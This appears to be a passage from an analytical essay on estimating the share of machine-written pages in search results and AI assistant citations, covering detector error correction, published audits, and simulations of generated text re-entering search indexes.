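Suppose a detector with a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 300 of 1,000 cited pages. The true share of machine-written pages is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or about 31%. The detector missed about 47 of the 313 machine-written pages and wrongly flagged about 34 human-written ones, so these errors nearly canceled out.

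They don't cancel when machine-written text is rare, because most of the flags may then be false. Here are the corrected shares for two observed shares if the true FPR is 3%, 5% or 7%:

| Observed share | FPR 3% | FPR 5% | FPR 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.9% | 31.3% | 29.5% |
| 8% | 6.1% | 3.8% | 1.3% |

The confidence interval should therefore include the uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the same correction to a different classifier, resamples both its data and its error rates 10,000 times. It sets the estimate to zero when the observed share is below the FPR.

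Some of the error cancels when a tester compares two lists, such as search results and citations. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, gives the algebra. If the detector has the same error rates on both lists, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With the rates above, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8, in the correct direction.

But error rates can differ a lot between kinds of page. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set an open version of the detector Pangram to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts. On web pages archived before 2022, which should contain almost no machine-written text, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. At those rates, the detector would flag 9.3% of a list of human-written pages if one in five were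 bilingual, compared with 4.5% if all were English-only.

The retriever can also affect the detector's error rate. Some detectors flag text because it is predictable, and a retriever that favors smooth prose may select the human-written pages that such a detector mislabels. The top results would then seem to contain extra machine-written text even if they didn't.

A tester can check for both problems by measuring the false positive rate separately for each list, using pages from the product's own results that a web archive saved before ChatGPT. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) does something similar for scientific papers, using ones from 2020 to 2022. It assumes that its detectors catch all LLM-generated text, so its estimates would be too low if they miss any.

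### Pages with mixed authorship

Many pages mix human and machine writing, and detectors disagree about them. Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors on 258 English texts that people had written together with current language models. The open Pangram model flagged 94% of the texts, while Binoculars, which relies on perplexity, flagged 34%. An audit could therefore report very different shares of AI-generated pages for the same set of pages, depending on the detector.

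In *DeGenTWeb*, He, Ardi and colleagues (2026) aimed to count only websites with little human input. To check that their method ignored lighter use of AI, they had language models rewrite the pages of 328 human-written sites. As intended, their classifier labeled at most three of these sites as mostly machine-written in any trial. But in a source-bias test, the machine-written half of a matched pair is also a model's rewrite of a human text, so the same kind of text can count as machine-written there and as human-written in a web audit.

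A model's draft edited by a person is harder to judge than a person's draft edited by a model, because the person's edits may remove the patterns that detectors rely on but leave the model's content in place. A tester should report mixed pages as a separate category and give the total with and without them.

### Measured shares in results and citations

The main academic audit of citations is *Synthetic Sources?*, by Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026). They submitted 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their web interfaces, because API answers can differ. The assistants cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 73% of them.

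In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026), who work for the marketing firm Graphite, checked the pages that ChatGPT cited for about 1,000 questions. Most of the questions ask for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city. *DeGenTWeb* tested ordinary search, using the titles of 10,000 how-to articles as Bing queries. It extended a pilot by He, Govindan and Madhyastha (2025), *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?*, which used 2,000 titles.

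| Study | What it sampled | Detector | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Pages cited by four assistants | Pangram, "likely" or "highly likely" AI | 16% |
| Druck and Smith | Pages cited by ChatGPT, January 2026 | GPTZero, AI or mixed | 38.9% |
| Druck and Smith | Pages cited by ChatGPT, June 2026 | GPTZero, AI or mixed | 42.7% |
| He, Govindan and Madhyastha | Sites in Bing's top 20, pilot | Binoculars, at least 15 pages per site | 10.0% of sites |
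| He, Ardi and colleagues | Sites in Bing's top 20, 2025 | Binoculars, 15 pages per site | 13.6% of sites |
| Visokay and colleagues | Random web pages, August 2026 | Two detectors, corrected for errors | 24% |

The 16% is probably too low. Pangram made no errors on 400 benchmark texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated news. If it misses as many cited pages and has no false positives, the true share is about 23%. An FPR of 1.5%, about the highest that the benchmark result allows, would lower this to 22%. (Some of the 105 articles may have been human-written, in which case Pangram missed fewer.)

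The published shares of machine-written citations are 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These seem to be percentages of all the pages each product cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't extract, so they aren't comparable with the overall 16%. If the researchers could extract text from ChatGPT's cited pages at the average rate, about 10% of the pages they could read were machine-written.

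That is still far below the 42.7% that Druck and Smith report for ChatGPT. The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap, because companies have a commercial reason to publish generated "best of" lists. In June, the share was 45.8% for comparison questions and 27.5% for the rest. Druck and Smith also counted mixed pages as machine-written and used a different detector. To Vima reports that an earlier Graphite study found that 18% of the articles ChatGPT and Perplexity cited were AI-generated, as were 14% of Google's top-ranked articles. The samples differ too much for the Graphite figures to establish a trend.

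The share of AI-generated pages in search results also has to be compared with their share of the web, and estimates of that baseline vary too. Constantin (2026), in *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship*, reports that the Pew Research Center found strong signs of AI authorship on about 10% of a random sample of webpages. Pew sampled only English pages and didn't correct for detector errors. Visokay and colleagues' corrected estimate for English-only pages is 33%.

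The assistants in the academic audit cite less machine-written text than the 33% expected in a random draw of English pages. Their retrievers could still have a source bias, because machine-written text is much rarer on the web's most linked-to sites (11.6% of pages) than on the least linked-to ones (27.5%). A search engine that ranks well-known sites higher will therefore show less of it, even if its embedding model scores machine-written prose higher than human-written prose.

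The Bing studies are also inconclusive because they compare Bing results with archive samples from different periods. The pilot found a higher share of mostly machine-written sites in Bing's results (10.0%) than in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web (4.3%), and presented this as a sign that search surfaces more of them. But the archive sample went back to 2020. Among sites that first appeared in the archive in 2024 or 2025, the share was 10.1%, about the same as Bing's. The larger study found a lower share in Bing (13.6%) than in the archive (20.9%), but its Bing results are from 2025 and its archive sample is from 2026. A fair comparison needs both samples from the same months. The pilot also found no significant sign that machine-written sites ranked lower within Bing's results.

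### What the feasible designs can establish

**Comparing citations with ordinary search results.** The tester submits the same queries to an assistant and a search engine on the same day, then compares the corrected shares for the citations and the search results. This measures what changes for a user who switches from one to the other, but it doesn't isolate the assistant's choice of citations, because the search results aren't the list it chose from. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that less than half of the links in Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, overlapped with the top ten ordinary results, and less than 60% overlapped with the top 100.

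The two lists can also contain different kinds of site. On medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found more government and academic health services in Google's ordinary results, and more commercial health publishers in its AI Overviews. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 5.8% of .gov pages and 29.5% of .com pages contain machine-written text. At those rates, about 18% of the pages in a list that was half .gov and half .com would contain machine-written text, compared with about 30% in an all-.com list, even if neither list favored machine-written prose. Comparing the share of such pages within each type of site removes most of this difference.

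**Using exposed result lists.** Some products show which pages the assistant looked at as well as which it cited. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) describes a study of roughly 14,000 conversations that found a substantial gap between the two, which varied by model. With both lists, a tester can estimate the shift at the answering stage as an operator would from a log, after correcting the shares for detector error. If the detector in the worked example flags 30% of the retrieved pages and 34% of the cited ones, the true shares are about 31% and 36%. The assistant therefore cited machine-written pages at 1.25 times the rate of human-written ones. The uncorrected shares would give 1.20.

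This is the best outside evidence about the answering model, although the machine-written pages may simply have been more useful. It doesn't show what the retriever left out. The displayed list may also be incomplete, so the tester should find out what the product includes.

A tester can build a replica of the product by crawling the pages that appear in its results and citations, then running public retrievers and language models on them. The tester can run all the controlled tests on the replica, including those that use matched rewrites of the crawled pages. The results apply to the public models and only suggest how the product might behave. The replica also lacks pages that the product never surfaced, unless the tester adds them from a wider crawl.

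Druck and Smith simulated the answering stage by giving GPT-5.2 Chat the text of pages that ChatGPT had cited, in random order and without web addresses. The model cited 9.4% of the machine-written pages and 7.4% of the human-written ones, but the difference disappeared once they controlled for quality scores from GPT-5.2. This is newer evidence that answering models have little general preference for machine-written text. However, ChatGPT had already chosen every original page in the pool, so the comparison would not capture any preference in that first choice.

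The model strongly favored articles expanded from its own earlier answers, citing 38.9% of them. After the same controls, this advantage was still 26 percentage points. Druck and Smith couldn't tell whether it came from the articles' style or from their content matching the model's own.

### What happens when generated text returns to the index

If assistants cite machine-written pages and people publish new pages based on the answers, a small preference for machine-written text could grow with each cycle. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with 200 questions from each of four collections. Five language models answered every question, and their answers were added to the index. The models then answered again using what the retriever found, and the process repeated for ten rounds.

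After the first round, machine-written text made up 81% to 86% of the top five results with the dense retriever BGE, and 20% to 58% with BM25. By the tenth round, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results in every collection. Retrieval accuracy fell over the rounds, but answer accuracy stayed about the same.

Much of this takeover would probably have happened even without source bias. Each round added about five texts per question, all written to answer that question, so ten rounds produced enough to fill the top 50. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the retrievers may have favored these texts because they were more relevant.

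The simulation by Yu and colleagues, whose shares appear in the previous section's log, added one generated page per question in each of 20 rounds. Answer accuracy stayed close to 68% with BM25 and rose slightly to 70% with GPT-5-nano as the ranker, so a monitor that tracked only accuracy would have missed the change in sources. The generated pages drew only on the real web pages in the starting pool, so the simulation tested the effect of a growing supply of generated text rather than feedback from earlier output.

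Druck and Smith fed a model's answers back into the pool of articles it searched. In their most realistic version, GPT-5.2 answered a question ten times, one answer became an article in the pool, and a search over the pool supplied the material for the next round. They counted a comparison question as "collapsed" when all ten answers named exactly the same items. Of 742 such questions, 7% were collapsed at the start and 74% at the end. Without the added articles, no collapse occurred. They measured the variety of answers and didn't test whether other models' articles would have the same effect.

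None of these simulations can predict the pace or size of the effect in live search. They add generated pages for every test question but no new human-written ones, and they leave out links, spam filters and site reputations. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 79% of the growth in machine-written text on the web since late 2021 has come from the less linked-to sites, which a search engine may rarely show. The simulations are probably most realistic for product comparisons, where marketers have a reason to publish articles aimed at particular questions.

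Repeating an audit with the same questions is a more direct way to look for feedback. In Druck and Smith's data, the share of machine-written pages among ChatGPT's citations rose by 3.8 percentage points between January and June 2026. At the recent rate of 10.8 points a year, the share among English-only web pages would have grown by about 4.5 points over the same five months. The two figures come from different detectors and kinds of page, but the growth of machine-written text on the web could explain the whole increase in citations.
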